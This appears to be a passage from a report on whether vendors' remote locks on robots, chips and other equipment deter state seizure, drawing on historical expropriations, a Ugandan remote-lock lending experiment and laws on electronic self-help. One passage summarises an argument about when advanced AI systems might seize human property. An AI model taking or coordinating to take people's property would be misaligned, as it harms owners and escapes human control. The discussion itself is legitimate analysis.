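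The lock can still deter seizure on these terms. After paying the vendor 250 and bearing the retaliation cost of 200, the state has 250 left, less than the 300 it used to collect in tax. So the owner may be safe even if everyone expects the vendor to make a deal, provided the vendor charges enough. A fee below 200 would make seizure profitable again.

The vendor may prefer that lower fee. Suppose the owner's business was worth 100 to the vendor. If the vendor quietly offers to serve the state for 190, the state gains 310 from seizing, the vendor earns 90 more than before, and the owner loses everything. A lock that the vendor controls therefore protects the owner only if something stops the vendor from selling access to the state.

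Thomas and Worrall found a related weakness in their own model. The firm's threat to abandon the host country for ever isn't fully believable, because both sides would gain by starting again after a seizure. The harshest believable punishment is a new agreement on the terms best for the firm. In an example with no bad years and no renegotiation, full investment is possible if the government values next year's income at half of this year's or more. With renegotiation, the weaker threat can still support full investment, but the government must value next year's income at about 71 per cent of this year's or more.

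### What could commit the vendor

A machine with an expiring authorisation stops working unless the vendor renews it. A shut-off command, by contrast, has to reach the machine, so a state could block it by cutting the cable. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the issuer could withhold such a licence from AI chips diverted to an unauthorised country. Expiring authorisations make the vendor better able to stop the machine, but they do much less to make it willing, since it can sell a renewal as easily as a repair.

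Reputation affects a vendor's willingness to use its lock. In the example, the vendor gained 90 by siding with the state. If other factory owners heard and withdrew business worth 9 a year for ever, the loss would cancel that gain at 10 per cent interest. A vendor with hundreds of customers could easily lose that much, so reputation looks like a decent safeguard as long as the deal becomes public. But some customers are governments, or firms close to them, and they may be more alarmed by a vendor that uses its lock than by one that doesn't.

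Opp finds that the threat is stronger when firms in several industries agree to punish a seizure together. He thinks such an agreement is more likely inside one conglomerate than among separate companies. To punish the seizure of the factory, the robot vendor and the model provider would both have to refuse to serve the state, and either could profit by staying when the other left.

If the vendor's home state orders a shutdown, the decision is no longer the vendor's. The US directive that made Anthropic shut down its two newest models arrived at 5:21pm on 12 June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), and Fortune (2026) reported that the models went offline late the same day. A government can therefore make a provider give up revenue within hours. But that directive was issued for national security reasons, not in response to a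 seizure, and governments may be slower to act to protect a factory owner. Thomas and Worrall describe Washington as reluctant to punish expropriating countries for fear of worsening relations with them.

ASML's threat to withhold service after a seizure is more credible than the robot vendor's. Most vendors' threats are doubtful because the vendor could later agree to service the equipment for whoever seized it. The Netherlands already forbids ASML to sell these machines to China, so after an invasion ASML presumably could not legally offer the new holder a service contract.

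A punishment that nobody can withdraw gives the punisher no further leverage. After the United States suspended aid to Sri Lanka in 1963 over seized oil facilities, the Sri Lankan government took over almost all the remaining ones because, as Thomas and Worrall put it, it "had nothing further to lose". A vendor that has permanently locked every machine in a country has likewise lost its leverage over that government, and may still have offices and unpaid invoices there to lose.

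### What the host state can do first

A state considering seizure can raise s by preparing. It can copy software and model weights while it still has access to them, train local mechanics and stockpile parts. It can also pressure the vendor's engineers in the country, as Russia pressured the staff at Zaporizhzhia, but it has less to gain. A local engineer may know how to repair a robot without holding the key that signs its software, and the vendor can keep that key abroad.

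Rival suppliers may help more than any of these. A competitor of the vendor has a commercial reason to replace its controllers, and a rival of the vendor's home state may pay for the work. The competitor doesn't have to replace the vendor's service completely. Suppose the state's preparations would maintain output at 500 without the vendor, instead of 200. The vendor's service then adds only 200, and splitting that equally costs the state 100. The state keeps 600, or 400 after retaliation, compared with 300 in tax, so seizure pays again if the preparations cost less than 100.

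In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) recommend that dependent states run AI models on their own computers, keep open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) in reserve, pool resources with neighbours, and negotiate guarantees of access. They think almost no state can train a leading model, because two countries control about 90 per cent of the computing power involved. The open-weight models held in reserve would be weaker than the closed models they replaced. In a test that simulated an attack on a corporate network, the open model Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so in six or seven. For a very different task, such as inspecting car parts, the gap may be small enough for a factory to accept.

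States can also act against the vendor before any dispute starts. In August 2026 the British government proposed powers over critical sectors, including energy, transport and data centres. A minister could order a company in these sectors to stop buying from a particular vendor, or to modify, disable or remove equipment already installed (Martin, 2026, *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*). The government would not have to tell the vendor. The powers would protect against risky suppliers, as the government intends, but removing a vendor's remote access would also raise s for any later seizure.

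### Where the power goes

A working lock shifts power from the host state to the vendor. In the example, it removes the state's ability to demand 200 more in tax. But the vendor can lock the robots at any time, not only after a seizure. If the owner could also produce only 200 with locked robots, the vendor's service would be worth 800 to it before tax, and an equal split would let the vendor ask for 400 at renewal. The owner has swapped a possible loss of 200 to the state for a possible loss of 400 to the vendor. The advantage for the owner is that a court can enforce a vendor's contract much more easily than a government's promise.

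No such contract binds the vendor's home state. Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access to Anthropic's models in June 2026 without warning or any contractual remedy. A home state can also influence what happens in another country without switching anything off. In November 2026 Malaysia advised its data centre operators not to host, lease space to or serve seven companies blacklisted by the US government, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026).

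According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the main objection to remote disablement is that many states will refuse to let one authority hold that much leverage over them. Researchers have suggested requiring several independent jurisdictions to agree before anyone can disable a chip, though nobody has worked out such a system in detail. It would make abuse harder, but it would also weaken deterrence, because a state planning a seizure would need only one friendly jurisdiction to block the shutdown. If all the jurisdictions instead had to approve each renewal of a chip's permission to run, any one of them could stop an innocent user's machines.

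### The fear of being next

Some owners are safe even though a much stronger party could easily take their property and run it. Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, attributes this to the fear that seizure would spread. His example is Alaska, which he estimates has roughly $1 trillion in wealth, excluding federal property. The other 49 states could amend the US Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and could win any civil war that followed. Assadi thinks affection for Alaskans is part of what stops them, but that the effect on other owners matters more. Owners everywhere would wonder whether they were next and would stop working and investing, leaving little to buy even for people who had lost nothing.

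In the seizure condition, c includes the damage to everyone's confidence, so it can be very large even when the victim is too weak to retaliate. Assadi is mainly asking whether advanced AI systems would seize human property. He argues that if many AIs held property of their own, each would have this reason to leave human property alone, whatever it thought of humans. Owners would respect each other's property because they all expected this of one another, and none would want to be the one to break that expectation.

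He also says the argument fails if a single AI is far ahead of everyone else, because it would need nobody's trust. It would fail too if AIs could coordinate almost perfectly, because they would have no reason to fear one another and might agree to respect property only among themselves. He thinks the danger is greatest when a powerful and sharply separate group suddenly meets a weaker one, as British settlers did in Tasmania.

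For automated infrastructure, other owners' fear of seizure most often breaks down when the victims belong to a clearly defined group, such as foreign owners. Thomas and Worrall cite a count of at least 1,535 firms in 76 developing countries that had to give up foreign ownership between 1960 and 1976, and local owners often had little reason to think they would be next. Alaska is close to the hardest case for a would-be seizer because it involves taking everything from fellow citizens. A government that takes one plant from a company based in a hostile country, under a published law and with some compensation, frightens far fewer people.

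A government that cares less about the future also has less fear of driving investors away. In Opp's model, seizures happen when a change of regime or a shortage of cash shortens the government's time horizon. Automation could weaken the fear too, because a state that already holds plants needing few workers and little new capital depends less on other people continuing to work and invest. It would still need parts and updates, so it would still depend on the vendor.

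The same fear can restrain vendors. A customer that sees another customer cut off will start looking for a second supplier. A cut-off that also hits friendly countries, as the one in June 2026 did, alarms more customers than one aimed only at a known enemy. But the vendor loses sales only if a second supplier exists, and a chipmaker worried about ASML's switch has nobody else to buy from.

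## The historical record of seized industries and equipment

Whether a state benefits from a seizure depends largely on how much output it can maintain without the owner and the suppliers. Researchers have used counts of expropriations to find out when governments seize property, and a few well-documented cases show what happened to production afterwards.

### Counting expropriations

Most research on these seizures draws on a list compiled by Stephen Kobrin, who searched US State Department reports, business periodicals and newspapers for cases from 1960 to 1979 in which developing countries forced foreign investors to give up property. He counted "acts", each defined as the forced divestment of any number of firms in one industry, in one country, in one year. Kennedy (1992), in *Relations between transnational corporations and Governments of host countries*, explains that firms would have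 been a poor unit because Anaconda Copper in Chile is not comparable to 233 tea estates in Sri Lanka. But a huge mining company and one small workshop can still each count as one act.

Michael Minor extended the list to 1992 in *The Demise of Expropriation as an Instrument of LDC Policy 1980-1992*, and Christopher Hajzler extended it to 2006. Esberg and Perlman merged the three lists in *Covert Confiscation* (2021) and found 628 acts of expropriation in 89 countries. In a longer series starting in 1922, more than half of all acts fall between 1970 and 1976. Oil, mining and farming make up 41 per cent of that series, and manufacturing makes up 24 per cent. Expropriations fell sharply in the 1980s and began to rise again in the mid-1990s, but they never returned to the level of the 1970s.

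About 54.5 per cent of the seizures that Esberg and Perlman could classify were open takings under a law or an executive order. In the others, the government forced a sale, made the investor renegotiate under threat, or let someone take the property outside the law. In 2003, for example, 25 policemen took over the offices of an American telephone operator in Ivory Coast. The government deplored the incident and said it had never expropriated a foreign company. Governments answerable to voters and a strong legislature seized openly less often, but they used the quieter methods nearly as much as other governments. Researchers are more likely to miss quiet seizures, so the true share of these is probably higher.

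### What predicted a seizure

A small number of governments carried out most of the seizures. Kennedy attributes 374 of 598 acts between 1960 and 1985 to 28 of the more than 300 regimes he studied. (His total comes from a different version of the list, so it isn't directly comparable with the 628.) He found that these regimes were mostly reacting against dependence on foreigners, which usually had colonial roots or came from foreign ownership of a vital industry such as copper or oil. Many had come to power in a coup or a revolution. Kennedy compared them with governments that seized more selectively, but he knew the outcomes when he read the histories, which makes a pattern easier to find.

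In *Reassessing the link between political stability and expropriation propensity*, Minor found that changes in political violence explained at most 6.5 per cent of the variation in expropriation across fifty countries. Minor was repeating, with the published data, an earlier study that had supported political instability as a cause. Violence had fallen in 35 of the countries. The strongest predictor in the earlier study was unstable export earnings, and Minor suggests that economic trouble causes both the unrest and the seizures.

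*Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector* (Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin, 2011), the best-known study of a single industry, covers 1960 to 2006. An earlier version, which the three economists described in a VoxEU article, covered 73 nationalisations up to 2002. It compared the timing of seizures with two measures of political institutions and with how far the oil price was above or below its long-run trend. Governments seized more often when the price was high and when the executive faced few checks. Both results held when the economists compared each country only with itself in other years. In their model, a price spike makes the immediate gain from seizure worth more than the future revenue a government would lose by driving investors away.

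Duncan (2006), in *Price or politics*, built a separate database for minerals and found the same link between price booms and expropriation, even in Australia and Canada. But in his data democratic governments were more likely to expropriate, the reverse of the oil result. Esberg and Perlman cite a study by Albornoz, Galiani and Heymann that found democracies expropriate more in industries that use little labour. Across these studies, price predicts expropriation fairly dependably, while democracy is a poor predictor. The owner of a robot factory in a democracy therefore has less reason to feel secure than the oil study alone would suggest.

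Seizures also spread from one country to the next. Mahdavi (2014) argues that a government faces much milder consequences for nationalising oil as more countries do it, presumably because investors can't punish them all. This may help explain why so many seizures happened within a few years in the 1970s. If the same pattern holds for automated infrastructure, data centres would be most at risk when computing power is scarce and another government has already seized one.

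### Four seizures compared

The counts record who took property and when, but not whether the new holder could run it. The four cases below give much better evidence of whether it could, though only the two oil cases have comparable measures of output.

| Case | What was at stake | Output before | Output after | Main missing input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, 1951 | Oilfields and the world's largest refinery | About 660,000 barrels a day in 1950 | Under 30,000 in 1952 | Buyers and tankers |
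| Venezuela, 2007 | Oil projects worth over $30 billion | Roughly 3 million barrels a day nationally in 2006 | About 0.5 million in 2020; near 1.2 million in November 2026 | Investment, skilled staff and light oil for thinning |
| Russia, 2022 | Leased aircraft worth about $10 billion | 111 million airline passengers in 2021 | 95 million in 2022; 112 million in 2024 | Parts and engine overhauls |
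| Nexperia, 2025 | A chipmaker bought for about $4.5 billion | About 70 per cent of shipments came from one Chinese plant | No reliable total | The plants on the other side |

### Abadan, 1951 to 1954

Iran nationalised the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, the British firm that later became BP, in the spring of 1951. The new state company asked tanker captains to sign receipts recognising it as the owner of the oil. They refused, and the tankers left empty. By the end of July the storage tanks at the Abadan refinery were full, and the refinery stopped.

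The last British technicians did not leave until early October, though most accounts stress their loss. Iranian engineers then restarted part of the refinery and supplied the home market. They might have struggled to run the whole site for long, but this was never tested because Iran lacked customers abroad. The big Western oil companies controlled most of the world's tankers and refused to handle Iranian oil. Anglo-Iranian threatened to sue anyone who bought it, and in January 1953 a court in the British colony of Aden awarded the company the cargo of the tanker *Rose Mary*. Courts in Italy and Japan sided with the buyers, though the quantities involved were small.

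The boycott was a credible threat because it cost the companies little. They raised production in Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Iraq and more than replaced the Iranian oil within two years, while Iran had no comparable way to replace its customers.

In August 1953 a coup backed by Britain and the United States removed Iran's prime minister, Mohammad Mossadegh. An agreement the following year left Iran with permanent title to the oil and refinery it had nationalised, but returned practical control to foreign companies, which ran them as a consortium and sold the output. Anglo-Iranian received 40 per cent of the consortium and £25 million in compensation from Iran.

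A state with more time can solve the staffing problem. In 1962, when Algeria became independent, its oil industry had nine Algerian managers and engineers and 562 foreign ones. By 1971, when the government took control of the French companies' oil operations, the industry had 970 Algerians and 381 foreigners in those jobs.

### Venezuela after 2007

In 2007 Hugo Chávez's government ordered foreign companies to give Venezuela's state oil firm, PDVSA, control of four large projects in the Orinoco Belt. ExxonMobil and ConocoPhillips abandoned their investments that June, according to VoxEU, while Total, Statoil, BP and Chevron gave up control but stayed as minority partners. Venezuela therefore took control without losing all of the foreign expertise. Bolivia's vice president described a similar policy that year, under which foreign firms could bring their machinery and earn profits but could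 never again own the oil and gas.

Production declined for years and then fell steeply after 2015, whereas in Iran it had collapsed straight away. The takeover was only one of several causes. PDVSA had already dismissed about 18,000 employees after a strike in 2002 and 2003, the government spent money that the fields needed, and the oil price crashed in 2014. In 2019 the United States imposed sanctions that closed PDVSA's main export market and cut off American supplies of diluent, the light oil that makes Orinoco crude thin enough to flow through a pipe. Nobody can cleanly separate these effects, so the fall in output from 3 million barrels a day to half a million doesn't measure how badly a state runs what it seizes. The case does show that a seizer can keep producing for a decade and still depend on an input from abroad.

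The companies that left went to arbitration. In 2019 a World Bank tribunal awarded ConocoPhillips about $8.7 billion. ExxonMobil won $1.6 billion in 2014, but a review panel annulled most of that award three years later. Collecting the money was harder. After winning a separate award of about $2 billion in 2018, ConocoPhillips moved to seize PDVSA's storage terminals and oil in the Caribbean. PDVSA agreed to pay, handed over part of the money and defaulted in 2019. The terminals gave ConocoPhillips leverage because they were outside Venezuela, in places where courts would enforce its claim.

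Foreign companies are returning to Venezuela under a new government. Chevron was producing about 280,000 barrels a day under a US licence, and BP, Eni, Shell and Repsol were following it (Martinez, 2026, *Chevron Boosts Venezuela Oil to 280,000 Barrels Daily*). That is nearly a quarter of national output, and the United States could stop this production by withdrawing the licence. In November the acting president announced that PDVSA had signed 84 oil and gas deals, but national output was still near 1.2 million barrels a day (Silva Santos, 2026, *Venezuela Says It Has Signed 84 Oil Deals*). The obsolescing bargain has partly reversed here, since the state again needs investors who can choose to go elsewhere.

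### Aircraft that Russia kept

Russian airlines were flying 515 leased foreign planes when the full-scale invasion of Ukraine began in February 2022, according to Meduza's *Russia moves to let airlines keep flying foreign-leased planes they never returned* (2026). The leasing companies demanded them back, and the European Union banned the supply of aircraft, parts, maintenance and insurance. Russia's government let the airlines keep the planes and insure them under Russian rules. After some planes were seized abroad, returned or bought, 407 were still in dispute.

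Bermuda, where many of these planes were registered, suspended their airworthiness certificates in March 2022. Russia put the planes on its own register and they kept flying. Nothing in an aircraft checks whether its certificate is still valid. The suspension mattered mainly abroad, where airports could refuse a plane and the leasing company could ask a court to seize it.

Russian airlines maintained the fleet by buying parts through dealers in third countries, taking others from grounded planes, and doing more repairs at home. Aeroflot sent an Airbus A330 to Iran for maintenance in 2023. Traffic fell in 2022, partly because European countries closed their airspace, but was back above its 2021 level by 2024. The traffic figures include other aircraft, but traffic could hardly have recovered this much if most of the seized planes had stopped flying.

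The parts ban hurt most where substitutes were scarce. The Russian airline S7 had to ground many of its Airbus A320neo jets because their new Pratt & Whitney engines needed overhauls that it couldn't get in Russia. Older engines were much easier to keep running because they had a large second-hand market and more mechanics knew them. Robots whose vendor has only one factory for a critical part are closer to the A320neo case.

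In June 2025 the High Court in London ruled that the leasing companies had lost their planes when Russia banned aircraft exports on 10 March 2022, and that their war-risk insurers had to pay. It awarded AerCap, the largest of the companies, just over $1 billion. Two of the insurers had already paid AerCap, $57.6 million from Chubb and $240 million from Fidelis. *Aviation insurers Chubb & Fidelis lose Russian aircraft claims case in London* (Corry, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the two lost an attempt to recover around $340 million. Law360's *New Russia Aircraft Trial Tests Claims Against Reinsurers* describes a further trial, in which reinsurers argue that Russian law bars the leasing companies from claiming directly under the airlines' insurance.

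Russia has paid for some of the planes anyway. Meduza reports that Russian airlines settled the claims on 204 of the 407 between 2022 and 2025. They probably did so in part because an aircraft with clear title is less likely to be seized abroad. In 2023, AerCap received about $645 million from a Russian insurer for 17 planes and five engines. More than 200 planes remain in Russia without a settlement, and the transport ministry wants the rules that let airlines fly them extended to the end of 2028. Insurers outside Russia have been the leasing companies' main source of compensation, so the judgments themselves added little to what the seizure cost Russia.

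### Nexperia a year later

China began blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants on 4 October 2025 and exempted chips for civilian use in November. The block was powerful because so much of the company's output passed through its plant in Dongguan. The head of Nexperia's Chinese unit told Yicai Global that about 70 per cent of the company's shipments had come from there.

Neither side could run the whole company, because the Dutch side had lost most of its packaging capacity and the Chinese side had lost its European wafers. At a product launch in August, an executive of the Chinese unit said it had gone from the wafer cut-off to mass production on larger, 12-inch wafers in under 11 months (Zhang, 2026, *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban*). A month later, the unit itself described an early trial stage that summer, which suggests that "mass production"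 was overstated.

No outsider can say how much the divided company now produces. Evertiq's *Nexperia says requests for China financial data met no substantive response* (2026) reports that Nexperia says its Chinese subsidiaries have not substantively answered its requests for financial data. Wingtech's revenue fell by 93 per cent in the first nine months of 2026, but probably more because of what it can no longer include in its accounts than because the factories shipped fewer chips.

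The dispute has moved to courts in China and the Netherlands. In Dongguan, Wingtech is seeking 8 billion yuan (more than $1.1 billion) and the return of its control of Nexperia. In Amsterdam, Nexperia is seeking $2 billion and alleges that Wingtech and its co-defendants built a competing supply chain in China, according to *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (Li, 2026). Wingtech rejects the claim. *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (Yicai Global, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to withdraw its Chinese claims and stop obstructing Nexperia, with penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech plans to appeal and maintains that the order has no effect in China, according to *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (Global Times, 2026).

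A sale might end the stalemate. The Dutch court-appointed officials are now asking investors whether they would buy a majority or minority stake, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). The officials deny planning to divide the company, but Wingtech says they proposed separating the Chinese operations. A split would mostly formalise an existing division, because each side has spent the past year trying to replace the part of the company it lost.

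### Gaps in the evidence

These cases and datasets cover only seizures that went ahead. Kobrin's list doesn't include plants that a government left alone because it decided it couldn't run them. A low count for an industry may therefore mean that its owners were well protected, or only that no government wanted what they had. Once expropriation became a realistic option, oil firms also delayed more of the benefits in their contracts, according to FREE Policy Briefs, much as Thomas and Worrall's model predicts. Such contracts reduce the number of seizures without making governments less willing to seize.

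The counts also combine mines, banks and factories, though a government needs very different things to run each. Weighting each act by its value would help, but GAO, the US government's auditor, found it virtually impossible to get complete figures even for American investments (*Nationalizations and Expropriations of U.S. Direct Private Foreign Investment*). No dataset records how much a plant produced after its seizure, which we would need to estimate *s*.

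The largest gap concerns remote disablement, because almost every act in these lists predates equipment that a vendor could stop from another country. In the four cases, outsiders cut off access to buyers, diluent, parts and wafers, and the new holders had weeks to years to look for substitutes. The Russian airlines had the most modern equipment of the four, but even there Airbus and Boeing could refuse to repair a jet and couldn't stop it from taking off. If the jets had needed a new code from the manufacturer every month, second-hand parts would not have kept them flying.

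## A field experiment with remotely locked equipment

Lenders have used remote switches on household goods for years. *Digital Collateral* (Gertler, Green and Wolfram, 2021) describes the researchers' experiment in Uganda with Fenix International, then the country's largest seller of solar home systems. The Quarterly Journal of Economics published the final version in 2024.

Fenix's most popular system produces 10 watts, enough for some lamps, a radio and phone charging. Customers pay for it in small instalments by mobile phone. If a payment is late, the battery stops supplying power until the next payment arrives. The household keeps the equipment, and Fenix doesn't have to send anyone to repossess it. Fenix offers its more reliable customers cash loans for school fees once they own their system outright, with the same lock as security.

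### One loan on three sets of terms

In May 2019 the economists sent a text message to 27,081 customers who had paid off their systems, and 3,300 replied that they were interested in a school-fee loan. The economists randomly assigned these people to four groups. A control group of 619 received no offer. The others could borrow 300,000 Ugandan shillings, about $81, if they paid a deposit of about $13. After a free week they owed 3,000 shillings a day for 100 days. The median borrower paid an annual interest rate of 92 per cent, which is high but in line with other small loans in Uganda.

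One group had to accept the lock as a condition of the loan. Another received the same offer without the lock. A third group agreed to the lock and then learned that Fenix would not use it.

The third group is there because a locked loan could perform better for two reasons. The lock may push people to pay, which reduces what economists call moral hazard, or it may put off those who expect to fall behind, which reduces adverse selection. The borrowers with the lock and the surprised borrowers had accepted the same offer, so a difference between them comes from the lock's effect on behaviour. The surprised borrowers and those offered no lock both had loans without one, so a difference between those two groups comes from who chose to borrow.

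| Group | Took the loan | Repaid in full within 200 days |
|---|---|---|
| Lock offered and used | 44% | 66% |
| Lock offered, then dropped | 46% | about 52% |
| No lock | 51% | 47% |

The lock therefore raised full repayment by 19 percentage points. Gertler and colleagues attribute about two-thirds of the gain to behaviour and one-third to selection. The selection estimate, about five points, is too imprecise to rule out zero. Some people in the surprise group heard the news before they paid the deposit, which slightly weakens the comparison. When the economists kept only people who paid before hearing it, behaviour still explained most of the effect.

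Among customers with a poor payment record on their original system, nearly all of the improvement came from behaviour, while among those with a good record it came mostly from selection. The lock deterred the households that valued their electricity most, since they had the most to lose if they could not pay one month.

Every borrower, with or without a lock, received text reminders before and after each due date, so the lock's effect is hard to explain as a dark house simply reminding people to pay. Every borrower also knew that failing to repay would end their access to future loans, so the experiment measures what a lock adds to that threat.

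### Returns to the lender and to households

The lock raised the lender's annualised rate of return by 38 percentage points in the 2023 revision of the paper and by 49 points in the version that Gertler and colleagues published in the journal. In the 2023 figures, the locked loans still lost an average of 3.7 per cent a month, compared with 6.9 per cent for the unlocked ones. For the experiment, Fenix had accepted riskier customers than it normally would and lent them more. Its earlier school-fee loans, which also used the lock, had earned 5.1 per cent a month, so a lender with a lock still has to choose its borrowers.

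In a family with three school-age children, an offer of credit raised the share of children enrolled from 88 to 91 per cent and spending on schooling by about a quarter per child. These gains were about the same with and without the lock, so they came from the credit. The lock matters to the children only because a company that wants to stay in business wouldn't offer the loan without it. The economists found no significant change in the households' debts or assets, and no increase in financial emergencies.

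The median household with a locked loan had no power from its system on 50 of the first 200 days. Some of those days were probably a choice, because a family could skip payment when it didn't much need the light. On other days the family had no money, so the lock cut off its electricity without getting Fenix any payment.

The economists' model separates these two situations. A household that has the money will pay if:

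share of the equipment's value that the lock removes × value to the household ≥ payment due

If a family values its electricity at 100 and owes a payment of 70, it has reason to pay when the lock would remove all of that value, but not when it would remove only half. A family that has lost its income can't pay in either case, and it loses 100 under the full lock instead of 50. A stronger lock therefore helps more people get credit but does more harm to those who can't pay because of bad luck. In the model, the best strength can be somewhere in between.

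### Why borrowers believed the threat

Ordinary repossession was hardly a threat in rural Uganda. Fenix had the right to collect a system after 180 days without payment, but did so in fewer than 5 per cent of defaults. Its customers lived far from good roads, some systems no longer worked by the time anyone reached them, and Fenix had little use for old parts. If a family owes $40, the trip costs $30 and the used system would fetch $10, Fenix would lose $20 by collecting it. A family that knows this can ignore the threat of repossession or ask for a discount. Gertler and colleagues describe this as a form of hold-up by the borrower, and the lock as a credible way to avoid it.

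Locking the battery costs Fenix almost nothing, so Fenix still wants to do it after the family has ignored the warning. Fenix can also unlock the battery immediately, so the family still has a reason to pay the $40. In the seizure example, the robot vendor's willingness to sell access back weakened its threat. Fenix doesn't have this problem because the family regains access by paying what it already owes. A reversible lock is therefore much better suited to collecting a debt than to punishing a seizure.

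Remote locking can create trade that would not otherwise happen, but it doesn't settle who gets the benefit. Gertler, Green and colleagues (2025), in *The Welfare Benefits of Pay-As-You-Go Financing*, studied nearly 29,000 people in Mexico who wanted to buy a smartphone on credit. The lender varied prices and down payments at random, and the economists fitted a model to people's choices to estimate what the loans were worth to them. Access to the loans was worth the same as a 3.4 per cent rise in income. This is an upper limit because some people could have borrowed elsewhere. The lender, which had little direct competition, earned a return of between 143 and 201 per cent a year. If competition had held that return to 25 per cent, borrowers would have gained the equivalent of 6 per cent of income.

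*The Welfare Benefits of Pay-As-You-Go Financing* also compares kinds of lock. Letting people miss a few payments before the phone locks would raise borrowers' gains by 5 to 14 per cent, but allowing too many missed payments would push prices up so far that fewer people borrow. A weaker lock, which disables only some features or works only part of the week, would leave borrowers worse off because repayment would fall and prices would rise. For the riskiest borrowers, physical repossession might be better than a lock, if a lender could do it at reasonable cost.

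Lenders may be able to get some of a lock's benefits without using one. In *Screening with Cash Deposits in Digital Credit Markets*, Gertler, Green and Wolfram found that requiring a refundable deposit deterred risky borrowers and substantially improved repayment, although it gave borrowers no new incentive to repay. Unlike a lock, a deposit can't cut off anyone's light, but borrowers need the cash up front.

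### Cars that would not start

A family can usually manage a night without a lamp, but a car's owner may suddenly need it far more than usual. Since well before the Uganda experiment, American lenders have fitted cars with starter interrupters, which let them disable the ignition remotely. By 2014 the devices were in about 2 million vehicles and were used in about a quarter of car loans to people with poor credit, according to *Starter Interrupters Expose Lenders to SCRA Risks* (Jensen, 2014). Jensen, a lawyer, argued that many of these borrowers would otherwise have got no loan.

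Van Allen (2014), in *Car Lenders Turn to Remote Disabling Devices for Missed Payments*, reported that the device maker PassTime said its products had cut late payments from as much as 29 per cent to 7 per cent. This points the same way as the Ugandan result but is much weaker evidence, because PassTime sells the devices and the figure does not come from a randomised experiment.

Atta-Krah (2023), in the Iowa Law Review, describes a lender that shut off a woman's car while she was driving her asthmatic ten-year-old daughter to an emergency room. Other borrowers complained that their cars had stopped on the freeway. The lender may be owed one instalment, and it doesn't know how much the driver needs the car at that moment. The Ugandan results don't measure this kind of loss, and average repayment can improve while a few people suffer harm far out of proportion to their debt.

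Lenders also lock the wrong cars. In August 2023 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sued USASF Servicing, which collected loans for a chain of car dealers in the Southeast. The company's policy was to sound warning tones for four days after a missed payment and disable the car on the fifth, unless the borrower had promised to pay. The CFPB alleged that USASF had wrongly disabled cars at least 7,500 times. At least 5,200 of these cases involved borrowers who were not in default or had promised to pay, and the company admitted to programming, system and human errors, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB sues auto loan servicer for UDAAP violations* (2023). Including warning tones, the CFPB put the number of wrongful activations at nearly 80,000.

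Locking equipment remotely is cheap, which makes the threat credible but also makes mistakes more likely. Unless its mistakes have consequences for it, a lender that can disable a car with a click has much less reason to check its records first than one that has to pay for a tow truck.

### The law on sellers who lock

In 1990 Logisticon, a small Californian software company, used a remote lock against Revlon, one of the largest cosmetics makers in the world. Revlon had hired Logisticon to write inventory software for warehouses in Phoenix and in Edison, New Jersey. Revlon said the software never worked properly, and on 9 October it announced that it wanted to cancel the $1.2 million contract and would withhold further payments until the faults were fixed. In the early hours of 16 October, Logisticon dialled into Revlon's computers and disabled the programs.

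Both warehouses stopped for three days and Revlon sent hundreds of workers home. Logisticon's president told Revlon by fax that he had been "forced into using the only leverage available" and could restore everything within hours of an agreement on payment. He restored it on 19 October and told reporters he had done so under some pressure. Revlon sued within days and called the fax extortion, according to The Seattle Times' *Revlon Business Halted After Software Repossessed By Phone* (1990). Revlon said the shutdown had delayed as much as $60 million in goods, more than 300 times the unpaid bill of $180,000, according to Time's *No Payment, No Lipstick*.

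Logisticon and Revlon also disagreed about whether Revlon owed the money, whereas in Uganda it is clear whether a payment has arrived. Logisticon was enforcing its own view of a dispute about quality, and Revlon had to get its warehouses working again before any court could rule.

American lawyers call this practice electronic self-help. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, which drafts model laws for states to adopt, tried to regulate it in the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA). The original text let a software seller disable a program after a breach of contract if it gave at least 15 days' notice, and let the customer claim damages for a wrongful shutdown. ACC, the corporate lawyers' association, warned that it would be difficult and sometimes impossible to get the notice to the right person, find outside counsel and get a hearing within 15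 days. SCL's *UCITA* predicted that the rule would strengthen software providers' position, except against large customers with the means to go to court.

In 2002 the drafters gave way and amended UCITA to ban electronic self-help, offering sellers a faster route through the courts instead, according to *Amendments to UCITA approved*. But a model law has no legal force until a state enacts it, and only Maryland and Virginia had adopted UCITA by 2003, according to the encyclopedia entry *Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act*. The ban shows what the drafters came to think was fair, but it gave most American businesses no protection.

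Directions from the Reserve Bank of India (2026), which take effect on 1 January 2027, forbid commercial banks from locking a borrower's phone, tablet or laptop unless the loan paid for that device and the contract expressly allows it. The bank must give notice and wait until the loan is 30 days overdue. It may then restrict functions gradually and apply the full restrictions after 60 days. Incoming calls, text messages and the emergency function must always work, and the lock must not stop the borrower from doing their job. An earlier draft proposed a 90-day wait, according to Deccan Chronicle's *RBI Proposes To Lock Loan Financed Phones In case Of Default* (2026).

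The bank must unlock the device within an hour after the borrower pays. It owes 250 rupees an hour for a wrongful lock or a late release, up to the amount of the loan. This penalty gives banks an incentive that USASF lacked to check for mistakes. The bank must also give up its access once the borrower has repaid in full, so it can't lock the device in a later dispute.

The Mexican results support some delay before locking, though they don't show whether 30 days is too long. They count against leaving most functions on, because borrowers would pay higher prices as a result. Emergency calls are an exception, since the Mexican lender also left them on and its lock was still strong enough to make its loans very profitable.

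### From households to factories and states

A robot vendor asked to lease to a small factory in a country where courts take years to return equipment might refuse or demand most of the price in advance. A remote lock like the one Fenix uses would let the vendor accept monthly payments, so the factory could get robots it could not otherwise afford. This part of the Ugandan result should apply fairly well to robots, because it depends only on the lock being cheaper than collection and on both sides being able to tell whether a payment has arrived.

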